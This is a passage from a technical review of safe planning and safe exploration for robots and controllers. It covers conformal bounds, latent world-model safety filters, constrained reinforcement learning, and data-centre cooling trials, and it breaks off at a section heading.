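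The adaptive conformal rule used in ConstrainedZero does not need exchangeable data, and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it in an RRT that plans around moving obstacles. But the rule guarantees only the average share of steps, over time, on which its bound is wrong. A 5% share permits 50 such steps in 1,000, and they may all come in a row. At ten steps per second, the bound would then be wrong for five seconds, probably when the surroundings had changed.

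## Does safety in a learned world model carry over to the real environment?

A robot that works from camera images is not given positions and speeds to plan with. An image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, most of them irrelevant to safety, and nobody can write down the dynamics of a bag that is about to spill. A world model uses recorded observations and actions to learn a shorter description of the scene and how that description changes. The planner searches inside the model, so its safety checks apply to predictions about the learned description, which may differ from the real scene.

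### From an image to a safety score

Most of these planners combine three learned functions:

$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t,a_t), \qquad r_t = \ell(z_t).$$

The encoder $E$ compresses the observation $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, a list of perhaps 32 or 500 numbers. The latent dynamics $f$ predict the next latent state from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. The safety function $\ell$ returns a score that is negative for unsafe states. To check a ten-step plan, the planner encodes the current image once, applies $f$ ten times and checks whether $\ell$ is negative for any of the predicted states.

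Each function can fail in its own way. If the encoder leaves out something that matters, such as the temperature of a pan, the other two functions cannot recover it. The dynamics function can mispredict the effects of actions that are rare in the data, and these errors compound over the plan. The safety function usually learns from encodings of real images, but the planner applies it to predicted latent states, which may not match any real image.

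Latent states also have no natural units. A designer can require 10 centimetres of clearance from a wall, but a distance of 0.1 between two latent states has no fixed physical meaning.

### Early planners in latent space

*LS3*, the sampling planner that loosens its safety test when no plan passes, compresses images into 32 numbers. One classifier predicts constraint violations, and a second predicts whether the robot could complete the task from a given state, based on its past successes. Every plan must end in a state that the second classifier accepts, so the accepted states act as a learned terminal safe set. The reasoning is that the robot can stay safe from such a state by finishing the task as it did before. But the classifier only approximates the set of past successes, and the paper acknowledges that such approximations give up the theoretical guarantees of earlier methods.

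*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost predictor to DreamerV3, an existing world model. Its planner uses constrained cross-entropy, which ranks safety before reward. Some samples come from a policy trained only for reward, which keeps the plans from becoming too cautious. A plan covers only a small part of a 1,000-step episode, so the planner scales the predicted cost up to the full length. For example, a predicted cost of 0.02 over ten steps counts as 2.

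A second version of SafeDreamer trains a policy in advance on imagined runs, with a Lagrange multiplier on cost, so the robot can act without searching. On five camera-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower cost. Huang and colleagues describe the result as nearly zero cost. Because this cost is averaged over episodes, it measures performance against a cost budget and does not show that the policy met a constraint at every step.

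The size of the latent state and the image reconstruction loss both strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost. Huang and colleagues conclude that safety improves when the model predicts safety-related states accurately. But accuracy alone was not enough, since a comparison planner that used the exact simulator still had trouble with moving obstacles. They attribute this to the planner's short horizon and its lack of any estimate of later costs.

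### Recognising when failure is unavoidable

If a robot yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets, the contents may be bound to spill before any have left the bag. A classifier that recognises spilled sweets gives this state a good score. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute a value that also accounts for the future:

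$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next state. In a deterministic model, $V$ is the worst score that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the present score is 1 but every available action leads to a state with value −1. Then $V$ is −1, and the robot should have acted earlier.

The resulting *latent safety filter* lets any policy control the robot while $V$ is positive and otherwise switches to the action with the best predicted value. $V$ cannot be computed exactly with hundreds of latent variables, so reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates it. This requires no accidents beyond those already in the training data. In a test with a simulated car, runs inside the world model lasted only 25 steps and started from encodings of recorded images, which kept the predictions from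 drifting too far from the data.

Because the formula takes an expectation, it can rate an action as safe despite a rare danger. An action with a 90% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10% chance of −1 has an expected value of 0.8, so the filter classifies it as safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that CVaR or the worst of several samples could replace the average.

Nakamura and colleagues' safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, and their filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements to keep a bag of sweets from spilling. They caution that even a perfectly computed value would offer assurance only with respect to the training data, so the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

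### What the camera cannot see

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when that representation lacks the relevant facts, and distinguishes two problems. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not show whether the robot is violating a constraint now. In a *prediction gap*, the observations show a violation once it happens, but not that one is coming.

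Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied the estimation gap with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows melting but not temperature. They trained one filter with the colour camera alone and another that also had an infrared camera. A third used only colour images as input, but its world model had to reconstruct the infrared images during training. The last column gives the infrared brightness at which each filter intervened, where 0.75 marks overheating.

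| Filter | Lifted the pan | Brightness when it intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 trials | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour, with infrared as a training target | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The colour-only filter often intervened in time, but its fallback action left the pan on the hotplate because its world model had not learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger. Training with infrared targets corrected this. The robot still could not measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

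An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the problem. A simple classifier that used the encoded colour images labelled 87% of them correctly, but mainly because most images were safe. When the safe and unsafe classes counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy propose instead measuring mutual information, here the share of the uncertainty about safety that an observation removes. They estimated this share at 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared.

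In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera shows spilled rice clearly, so its mutual information was 96%, but the camera cannot show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once.

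If a designer had included "full or empty" as a state variable, the robot could have kept a belief over both possibilities and poured cautiously. A learned latent state may have no such variable. More images from the same camera would not add one, so this is not the kind of model uncertainty that more data can reduce.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used split conformal prediction to set a stricter limit on the predicted spill probability. To let at most 12% of spills through, they needed a limit of 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch. With a full bottle, each version then spilled in 7 of 50 trials (14%), close to the target. With an empty bottle, the version with touch poured in 60% of trials and the colour-only version in 18%. The colour-only robot therefore kept spills down by refusing to pour in most trials, whether the bottle was full or empty.

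### Improving a plan by convex approximation

Sampling planners use a constraint to rank or reject plans they have already drawn. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, instead uses it to direct the search. The barrier is a neural network that predicts the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state. After subtracting a safety margin, the planner requires this distance to shrink by at most 5% per step. *Successive convex programming* (SCP) then improves a plan as follows:

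1. Simulate the current plan in the world model.
2. Replace the dynamics, the reward and the barrier condition with linear approximations around that plan.
3. Solve the approximate problem, a quadratic program, with penalties for moving far from the current plan and for breaking the barrier condition.
4. Simulate the new plan in the world model. Accept it if it achieves at least a quarter of the improvement that the approximation predicted. Otherwise, penalise large changes more heavily.
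5. Repeat until the plan stops changing, for at most 40 rounds.

The linear approximation is useful only if the networks are smooth. Younger limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input and rounds off the kinks in the activation functions. The error of the approximation is then at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the network's input and $\beta$ depends on these limits. In one example from the paper, $\beta$ is at most 104. The bound is then 0.005 for a change of size 0.01 but 0.52 for one of size 0.1, so the planner moves in small steps.

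SCP is a local method that makes small changes to the current plan. If that plan passes a pit on the left, SCP will not find a better route on the right. Younger therefore also tested a version that starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search, with six rounds of 512 samples.

The tests used two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, and an episode ends at the first violation. All planners used the same world models, learned from recorded data alone. To match SCP's computing time, MPPI and CEM drew 65,536 samples per round, 128 times as many as SCP drew in its starting search. In the main comparison, SCP with a sampled start violated a constraint in 21% of 240 episodes, compared with 25% for both MPPI and CEM. The 95% intervals for both differences include zero, so the data do not show that SCP is safer.

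The small lead also depended on how tightly Younger limited the networks. The table shows SCP's violation rate minus each alternative's, in percentage points.

| World models | Against MPPI | Against CEM | Against SCP without a sampled start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate limit (main comparison) | −3.8 | −3.3 | −36.7 |
| Tight limit | +1.7 | +3.8 | −23.3 |
| No limit | +1.7 | +1.7 | −30.0 |

Averaged over all the models, SCP was about as safe as the samplers when it started from a sampled plan. Without one, it failed in 58% of episodes in the main comparison, so most of its safety came from the sampled plan.

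SCP earned more reward at equal computing time when the horizon was 20 or 30 steps instead of 10, but planning then took 2.2 to 3.6 seconds per step. At a horizon of 20 steps, samplers using only 512 samples per round earned about as much in far less time.

### Warnings without a fallback

An advantage of SCP is that it can indicate when it has found no safe plan nearby. The quadratic program may violate the barrier condition, but violations add a penalty to its objective. If the plan stops changing while it still violates the condition, no small change would make it safe in the model, provided that the penalty weight exceeds the relevant Lagrange multiplier, which is the same condition that makes a penalty exact. A sampler that finds no safe sequence, by contrast, may have drawn too few samples. SCP's result is only local, however, and a safe plan may still exist further away.

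This infeasibility signal helps explain why a larger safety margin can increase violations. On the harder task, with 10 hazards and 10 vases, raising the margin from 0 to 0.2 metres cut the violation rate from 37% to 13%, but raising it to 0.5 metres increased the rate to 43%. At 0.5 metres, SCP reported no safe plan nearby on 26% of steps, compared with none at a margin of zero.

A simpler warning, which works for every planner, is to check before the robot acts whether the chosen plan meets the barrier condition in the model. With margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps after a plan failed this check. For SCP with a sampled start, a violation followed about one in 2,000 steps when the plan passed and about one in 30 when it failed. The gap was similar for MPPI and CEM, so the warning's usefulness comes from the learned barrier.

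In these tests, the model rarely predicted that a plan was safe when it soon led to a violation. Far more often, it flagged the plan and the robot carried it out anyway, because the planner had no fallback. Younger proposes using the infeasibility signal to trigger one. It is unknown how many violations this would prevent, since a warning may come too late for the robot to stop. A fallback triggered by every flagged plan would also interrupt the task often, given that about 29 in 30 flagged steps were not followed by a violation.

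The success of these warnings also depends on the sensors. The robot had lidar, which measures the distance to each hazard directly, and Younger assumes that every observation contains such a measurement. The colour camera above the wax did not provide one.

### Turning latent predictions back into motion

*JEPA-Shield*, by Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, adds the missing fallback and checks constraints in physical units. It leaves the world model, which predicts compressed image features, unchanged and adds two networks. One converts the predicted latent states into the vehicle's future positions and headings, and the other marks the unsafe areas in the current image.

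Conformal prediction then bounds the error of the whole predicted motion, from image to position. For each of 1,000 held-out runs, the method divides the error at each step and coordinate by a typical scale $\sigma$ for that step and coordinate, and records the largest result as the run's score. If $\hat q$ is the 95% bound on this score, the planner allows for an error of up to $\hat q\,\sigma$ in each coordinate at each step. For example, if $\sigma$ is 20 centimetres and $\hat q$ is 0.8, it allows for 16 centimetres in either direction.

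The shield checks all the positions and headings within these bounds. This matters especially for a tractor with a trailer, because an error of 5 degrees in the angle between them moves the far end of the trailer sideways by about 9 centimetres per metre of trailer. As in the team's earlier shielded planner, an action passes only if the vehicle can still stop safely after it, and the planner checks every sampled plan as well as their average.

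The tests simulated parking in three settings, with 96 scenarios in each. The third was a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. A run counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, for the tractor-trailer, jackknifed. The table shows the share of runs in which the vehicle parked successfully without any of these events.

| Planner | Car | Tractor-trailer | Car, photorealistic |
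|---|---|---|---|
| Safety probe with a penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| JEPA-Shield without conformal bounds | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The safety probe, a network, predicts the vehicle's clearance directly from latent states, and its planner penalises plans with negative predicted clearance. With this method, 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of runs were unsafe in the three settings. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues point out that the probe adds its own errors to those of the imagined run, and that a finite penalty does not certify that a plan is safe.

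On the tractor-trailer task, the shield cut unsafe runs from 33 (34.4%) to zero. Successes rose from 58 to 79 and safe failures from 5 to 17, so the shield did more than stop the vehicle whenever it was in danger. Without the conformal bounds, the shield checked only the predicted path, so some runs in the first two settings were unsafe again.

### What 288 safe runs can show

The full method had no violation in 288 runs. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{288}$. This falls to 5% when

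$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/288} \approx 0.0103.$$

At 95% confidence, the true rate of unsafe parking manoeuvres could therefore still be as high as about 1%. For the tractor-trailer alone, with 96 runs, it could be as high as about 3%. The uncertainty is greater if the runs are not independent, for example because all runs in a setting share one trained model and its errors.

The theorem does not fill this gap. It states that a returned plan satisfies the constraints with at least 95% probability, but with several restrictions:

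- It covers a plan that the vehicle executes *without replanning*. In the tests, the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. One successful tractor-trailer run lasted 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and adding up a 5% risk for each gives no useful limit for the run.
- It assumes *conservative obstacle geometry*. The conformal bounds cover errors in predicted motion only, so if the second network fails to mark a parked car, the shield can approve a plan that hits it.
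- It applies only at the *end of each 0.2-second block* of actions. At the top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle can travel 30 centimetres between two checks.

The theorem also requires the chosen plan to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Those runs followed recorded actions from experts and controllers, whereas the planner executes plans it has optimised against the model. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it separately.

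### Keeping the safety margin in latent space

Some constraints are hard to express as positions and obstacles, for instance when a robot handles a rope. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does the whole calculation in latent space. Its planner chooses a latent path and a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it. The planner also computes a tube around the path that should contain the true latent state despite prediction errors, much as tube-based MPC does in physical space. A network trained on images labelled safe or unsafe scores the latent states, and every state in the tube must score as safe. The tube must also stay within the region that the calibration data cover, which discourages plans that exploit unfamiliar parts of the model.

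Conformal prediction bounds the one-step prediction error. Each step is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/T$, which keeps the total over $T$ steps below $\delta$. For $\delta = 5\%$ and $T = 20$, each step is allowed 0.25%, and a finite bound requires at least 399 errors measured on calibration data. A second calibration sets the minimum safety score for a state, so that the planner seldom accepts an unsafe image as safe.

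The theorem guarantees that the latent states stay inside the tube with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes that prediction errors under the new controller are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and that the planner's error sets contain the errors along the path the robot actually takes. It also treats deviations from the planned path as linear. Staying inside the tube keeps the real robot safe only if the safety network is accurate for the states there, which the theorem does not cover.

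Nath and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three tasks. A two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that were safe, then the share that were safe and reached the goal.

| Task | Full method | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
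|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100%; 100% | 100%; 97% | 100%; 100% |
| Cube | 94%; 94% | 31%; 28% | 0%; 0% |
| Rope | 100%; 89% | 69%; 61% | 37%; 37% |

The tubes accounted for the better results on the cube and rope tasks and added little computing time. The filter had the same design as Nakamura and colleagues' filter, but here it performed well only on the arm. On the rope task, its learned value failed to separate safe states from unsafe ones, so the high F1 score in the earlier tests did not carry over to a new task. With 35 runs per task, a method with no observed violations could still have a true violation rate of about 8%.

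*Pixels to Proofs* and *JEPA-Shield* have not been compared on the same tasks, and they need different things from the designer.

| | JEPA-Shield | Pixels to Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for training | Vehicle positions and maps of unsafe areas | Images marked safe or unsafe |
| Where it checks constraints | Physical space | Latent space |
| What the conformal bounds cover | Motion over the whole plan | Each latent step, and the safety score |
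| Response to prediction error | Wider bounds and a plan to stop | Tighter constraints and feedback |
| Unsafe runs in simulation | 0 of 288 | 2 of 105 |

An engineer can check JEPA-Shield's predicted positions against physical measurements, whereas a latent tube is hard to inspect. However, JEPA-Shield needs a known way to stop safely and assumes that obstacles stay still during the plan. Nath and colleagues' method needs neither a stopping manoeuvre nor a map, but it relies on a classifier to assess predicted latent states, which do not come from camera images. They also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the basic planner without the tubes or the safety constraint.

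## Can an agent learn its model without breaking a constraint?

Unlike the planners in the previous section, which learned from existing data, an agent that learns on the real system has to collect its own, and it can only be sure what an action does by taking it. The robust cross-entropy method, for example, broke its constraint hundreds of times on one task while learning. Some methods avoid nearly all violations, but they all start with knowledge that the agent did not get from its own trials.

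### Two environments that look the same

Suppose a vehicle is at the edge of a pit and has two commands, A and B. In one environment, A drives the vehicle away from the pit and B drives it in. In the other, the effects are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it tries a command. If it picks A with probability $p$, it falls in with probability $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, whatever $p$ is.

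A better planner cannot improve on this, because nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the two cases. Waiting does not guarantee safety either, because in a third environment that looks the same, the ground may be about to give way. Kandel and Moura (2020) also conclude in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control* that nobody can guarantee safety for an agent that knows nothing about the system.

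Even an agent that knows exactly what its controls do may know too little. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study systems of the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $g(x)$ describes how the action $u$ moves the state and $f(x)$ is the drift, such as a current that carries a boat. Suppose the boat is at the edge of its safe area, and the agent knows $g$ but not the current. Whatever thrust it picks, some current would be strong enough to carry the boat out. Ray and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee zero violations from a single snapshot of the state.

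A moment of history changes this. The boat's present velocity shows the combined effect of the current and the last action. Since neither the position nor the drift can jump, a new action gives the velocity

$$\dot x_{\text{new}} = \dot x_{\text{old}} + g(x)\,(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}),$$

which no longer contains the unknown drift. Suppose the boat is moving towards the rocks at 1 m/s, and each extra unit of thrust is known to add between 0.5 and 2 m/s in the other direction. To move away at 0.1 m/s or more, the agent raises the thrust by 2.2 units. This adds at least 1.1 m/s, even if the engine is as weak as it could be.

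The amount of history needed does not grow with the number of state variables. But the agent must know which directions its actions push the state and roughly how strongly, and the actions must be able to change every state variable directly. A car fails the last condition, because braking changes its speed at once but its position only later. The proof also assumes the agent can make corrections of any size. For real actuators, whose corrections are limited, Ray and colleagues suggest a wider safety margin so that smaller corrections are enough.

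### What the agent has to know in advance

Most methods for safe learning rely on one or more of three things. The agent can fall back on a known safe policy, such as the program that already runs a plant. It can experiment within a safe starting region, such as low speeds in an empty car park. It can also use a bound on how fast the dynamics vary to draw conclusions about actions it has not tried.

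Suppose a car has taken a bend with its wheels at 10 degrees and stayed 1 metre from a pit. If each extra degree shifts the path by at most 20 centimetres, every angle below 15 degrees is safe. The car can then try 14 degrees. If it measures a clearance of 60 centimetres, every angle below 17 degrees is safe. Without the bound, even 10.1 degrees might send the car into the pit. The bound has to come from physics or engineering, because data can disprove it but can't rule out a sudden change between two tested angles.

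Kandel and Moura assume less about the start, only that the agent has one safe first action. Their controller sets its distance from each constraint based on its prediction errors so far, and at first it plans only one step ahead. They applied it to fast charging a lithium-ion battery and to a car that avoids obstacles while learning its own dynamics. But past errors are of little use for predicting the error on an action unlike the earlier ones. Unless something else limits what the second action can do, the problem of the swapped wires recurs at the second step.

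### Zero or bounded violation

Liu and colleagues quantify the benefit of knowing a safe policy in advance. Their agent faces a constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions, and does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. It learns over $K$ episodes, and the expected cost of its policy should stay within a budget $d$ in each one. It starts with a policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the budget.

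The algorithm estimates every cost and reward from the data and gives each estimate a margin of error, which shrinks as the agent takes the same action in the same state more often. It adds each margin to its estimate, which makes the costs pessimistic and the rewards optimistic. At first, the agent repeats the known policy. Once that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$, the agent switches to whichever policy has the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

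With high probability, every policy the agent uses stays within the budget. The agent's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy within the budget, grows as $\sqrt{K}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the total regret is ten times as large, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth. The regret bound is also inversely proportional to $d - c_0$, so it is much looser when the known policy barely meets the budget.

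If the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not which one it is, it cannot guarantee zero violation. In the swapped-wires example, if falling in costs 1 and the budget is 0.25, any first policy has an expected cost of at least 0.5 in one of the two environments. For this case, Liu and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier and a budget that starts tighter and relaxes as the agent learns. The total violation stays below a constant however long the agent learns, whereas with earlier algorithms it could grow as $\sqrt{K}$.

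A bound on total violation can still be very large. With 100 states, ten actions, ten steps per episode and a margin $d - c_0$ of 1, it is about a trillion units of cost, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. On the same assumptions, the regret bound for the first algorithm is uninformative until about 100 billion episodes, because before then it exceeds all the reward the agent could lose. Real performance may be far better than these worst cases. The measure of total violation also lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it, and both results limit expected cost rather than the cost of single runs.

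### Growing the safe set

When states are continuous, an agent cannot count its visits to each one. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, instead keep a set of all the dynamics models that are consistent with the data, using error bounds from a Gaussian process. Their agent learns during one continuous run, without ever being reset to a starting state. It repeats the following steps:

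1. Consider only plans that satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under *every* model that is still plausible.
2. Among these, choose a plan that leads, under *at least one* plausible model, to a state and action whose outcome is still uncertain.
3. Carry out the plan and record what happens.
4. Remove the models that do not fit the new data, which lets more plans pass the first step.
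5. Stop when no safe plan leads anywhere uncertain.

Suppose an agent is driving a car 10 metres from a wall and knows only that the brakes can slow it at between 3 and 8 m/s². In the worst case, 3 m/s², the car can stop in time from a speed of up to $\sqrt{2 \times 3 \times 10}$, or 7.7 m/s. A braking test at 5 m/s narrows the range to between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². This raises the speed limit from the same distance to 10.5 m/s, and the test stayed within the old limit. If braking might be weaker at higher speeds, one test is not enough, and the agent has to raise the speed in several stages.

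In the second step, the agent uses a model that may be wrong to plan a path to an informative state, so it may never get there. Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something either way. If it follows the predicted path, it reaches the state and takes the measurement, and if it strays far from the path, the deviation shows where the model was wrong.

Their main theorem states that, with high probability, the agent satisfies its constraints at every step, finishes exploring after a limited number of plans, and can by then certify every policy it could have reached through safe exploration, up to a chosen tolerance. The constraint is therefore pointwise, except for a small probability that the error bounds were wrong from the start. The theorem assumes bounded noise, a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are, and a starting region in which the agent can stay safe and move about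 under every model it initially considers plausible.

Noise limits how small the tolerance can be, and this minimum grows quickly with the length of the plan. To be sure of learning something, the agent has to look for outcomes whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Suppose the measurement threshold and the noise are both 1 centimetre, the relevant errors can grow by 10% per step, and the uncertainty changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. According to the paper's formula, the agent then needs to look for uncertainties of at least 4 centimetres if its plans have ten steps, and about 90 centimetres if they have 40. It may therefore stop exploring while its model is still quite inaccurate.

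Prajapat and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can use far fewer measurements in the worst case. For one common type of Gaussian process, their upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor raised to a power that grows with the number of state variables. With six variables and a tolerance of 0.01, they differ by a factor of nearly a million.

A second algorithm, SageDynX, learns only what the task requires. It compares an optimistic estimate of the best possible reward with a pessimistic estimate of what it can already achieve safely, and stops exploring when the two are close. It also replans from its current state, so it always has a safe way back but rarely has to take it. In simulation, a drone followed a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and a racing car followed a track. In both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two other agents, one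 that never learned and one that explored before pursuing the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

### Safe behaviour on the far side of a gap

Exploration in small safe steps can miss good policies. Suppose a motorcycle stands before a ditch. It is safe if it stays put or if it crosses at more than 15 m/s, which is fast enough to clear the ditch. At any speed in between, it falls in, so an agent that raises its speed only in small safe steps will never find the jump.

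Prajapat and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. Their theorem covers only policies that can be reached, through a continuous chain of safe policies, from those the agent can already certify as safe. "Close to optimal" therefore means close to the best of these reachable policies, and the best policy overall may be much better. Kandel and Moura's related "tightrope assumption" requires that safe routes not be so narrow that any deviation is fatal, since the agent must deviate to explore.

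More data from the safe side may not help, but outside knowledge can. A simulator or a recording of another motorcycle might show that the jump works. An expected-cost budget also permits more exploration than a pointwise constraint. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the agent can attempt the jump in 1% of runs and stay within budget, even if it falls every time. Few operators would accept that for a motorcycle with a rider, but some might for a cheap robot.

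### Handing over to a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that someone has trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Their method, SOOPER, lets a bolder policy act for as long as the cautious one could still finish the run within the budget. Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it checks whether

$$\sum_{i<t} \gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

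The sum is the cost so far. $Q$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, plus a penalty for model uncertainty along the way. If the test fails, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the budget is 10, the run has cost 4 so far, and the model predicts a further cost of 3 (ignoring the discount). In familiar surroundings with an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9, so the agent takes the bold action. In unfamiliar surroundings with a penalty of 4, the total is 11, so it switches to the cautious policy. As the agent collects more data, the penalty shrinks and it switches less often. The test resembles a shield with a backup plan, but it limits only expected cost.

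The bold policy trains inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm. An imagined run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the bold policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned. It therefore learns to keep control only where it can do better than the cautious policy. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to explore.

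Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a well-calibrated model and a cautious policy that stays within the budget under every model the agent initially considers plausible. The program they tested measures uncertainty by how much a group of neural networks disagree. They found these estimates reliable, but the estimates are not guaranteed to be calibrated as the theorem requires.

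In five simulated tasks, SOOPER learned under dynamics that differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. It stayed within the cost budget throughout learning in all five, and it earned the most reward, or close to it, among the methods that did so. It also stayed within the budget when it learned from camera images and when the cautious policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simple simulator, and the car then learned on the real track, making 60 decisions per second. After training, it earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. Its measured cost, averaged over five repetitions, stayed within the budget throughout learning. The method needs someone to reset the car after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets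 and handling constraints on particular states as open problems.

### Three hours on a server floor

Data-centre cooling suits cautious starting policies because operators already have rule-based controllers with a long record. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) uses this application as a motivating example and notes that the risk of overheating is especially high early in exploration. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes Google's earlier trial of such exploration on a working server floor.

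Lazic and colleagues' controller set the fan speeds and water valves of many dozens of air-handling units. Its initial model predicted no change, whatever the controller did. It then varied every fan and valve at random for three hours. Each setting had to stay in a range that past operating data had shown to be safe, and it could change only by a limited amount every 30 seconds, to protect the hardware. Where no such data exist, they propose starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

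These limits applied to each control separately, not to the temperature. They would have allowed every fan to run at its lowest speed at once, although dozens of independent random settings are very unlikely to coincide this way. The main protection was the record of earlier operation, which showed where the agent could experiment.

After the three hours, the controller fitted a linear model and replanned every 30 seconds. The limits on fans and valves remained hard constraints, while the planner only penalised deviations from the target temperature and pressure. Temperature and pressure stayed close to their targets most of the time. The table compares the controller's running costs, in the units of the planner's objective, with those of the existing controllers when both aimed for the same targets.

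| Temperature of incoming water | Server load | Existing controllers | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 |

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) quotes the 17.9% reduction in the last row as the cost saving, but the saving in money was 6%, or about 9% when the new controller directly regulated the air in front of the servers. The comparison covered one day of the new controller and a week of the old ones, and used only the roughly 74% of measurements close to the targets.

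Lazic and colleagues also tested whether the random exploration was necessary. They trained a second model on a week of data from the existing controllers instead of three hours of exploration. The controller that used this model cost 7% more to run than the one trained on exploration. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their data contained little information about the effects of the fans and valves. A third model was trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it currently estimated to be best, and its running costs were 27% higher. An agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best may therefore stay safe but learn very little.

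### Later cooling controllers

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report live tests on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their agent draws 100,000 possible combinations of settings. A group of neural networks predicts the energy use of each one and its effect on 24 constraints. The agent discards a combination if

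$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c > u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a constrained quantity, $\sigma_c$ the networks' disagreement and $u$ the limit. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty, and occasionally a more informative one.

The agent alternated daily with the existing controller and saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it met the comfort constraints about as often as the existing controller. Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that future measurements would stay within hard limits. Their filter enforces the limits only if its predictions are correct, and the building's management system checks each action again and can change it. Small violations were acceptable here, but they would not be at every plant.

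A production data centre has since saved 14 to 21% with offline reinforcement learning, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. Offline methods learn only from recorded data, which avoids risky experiments but limits the agent to whatever variety of data the old controllers produced.

### When the system changes after learning

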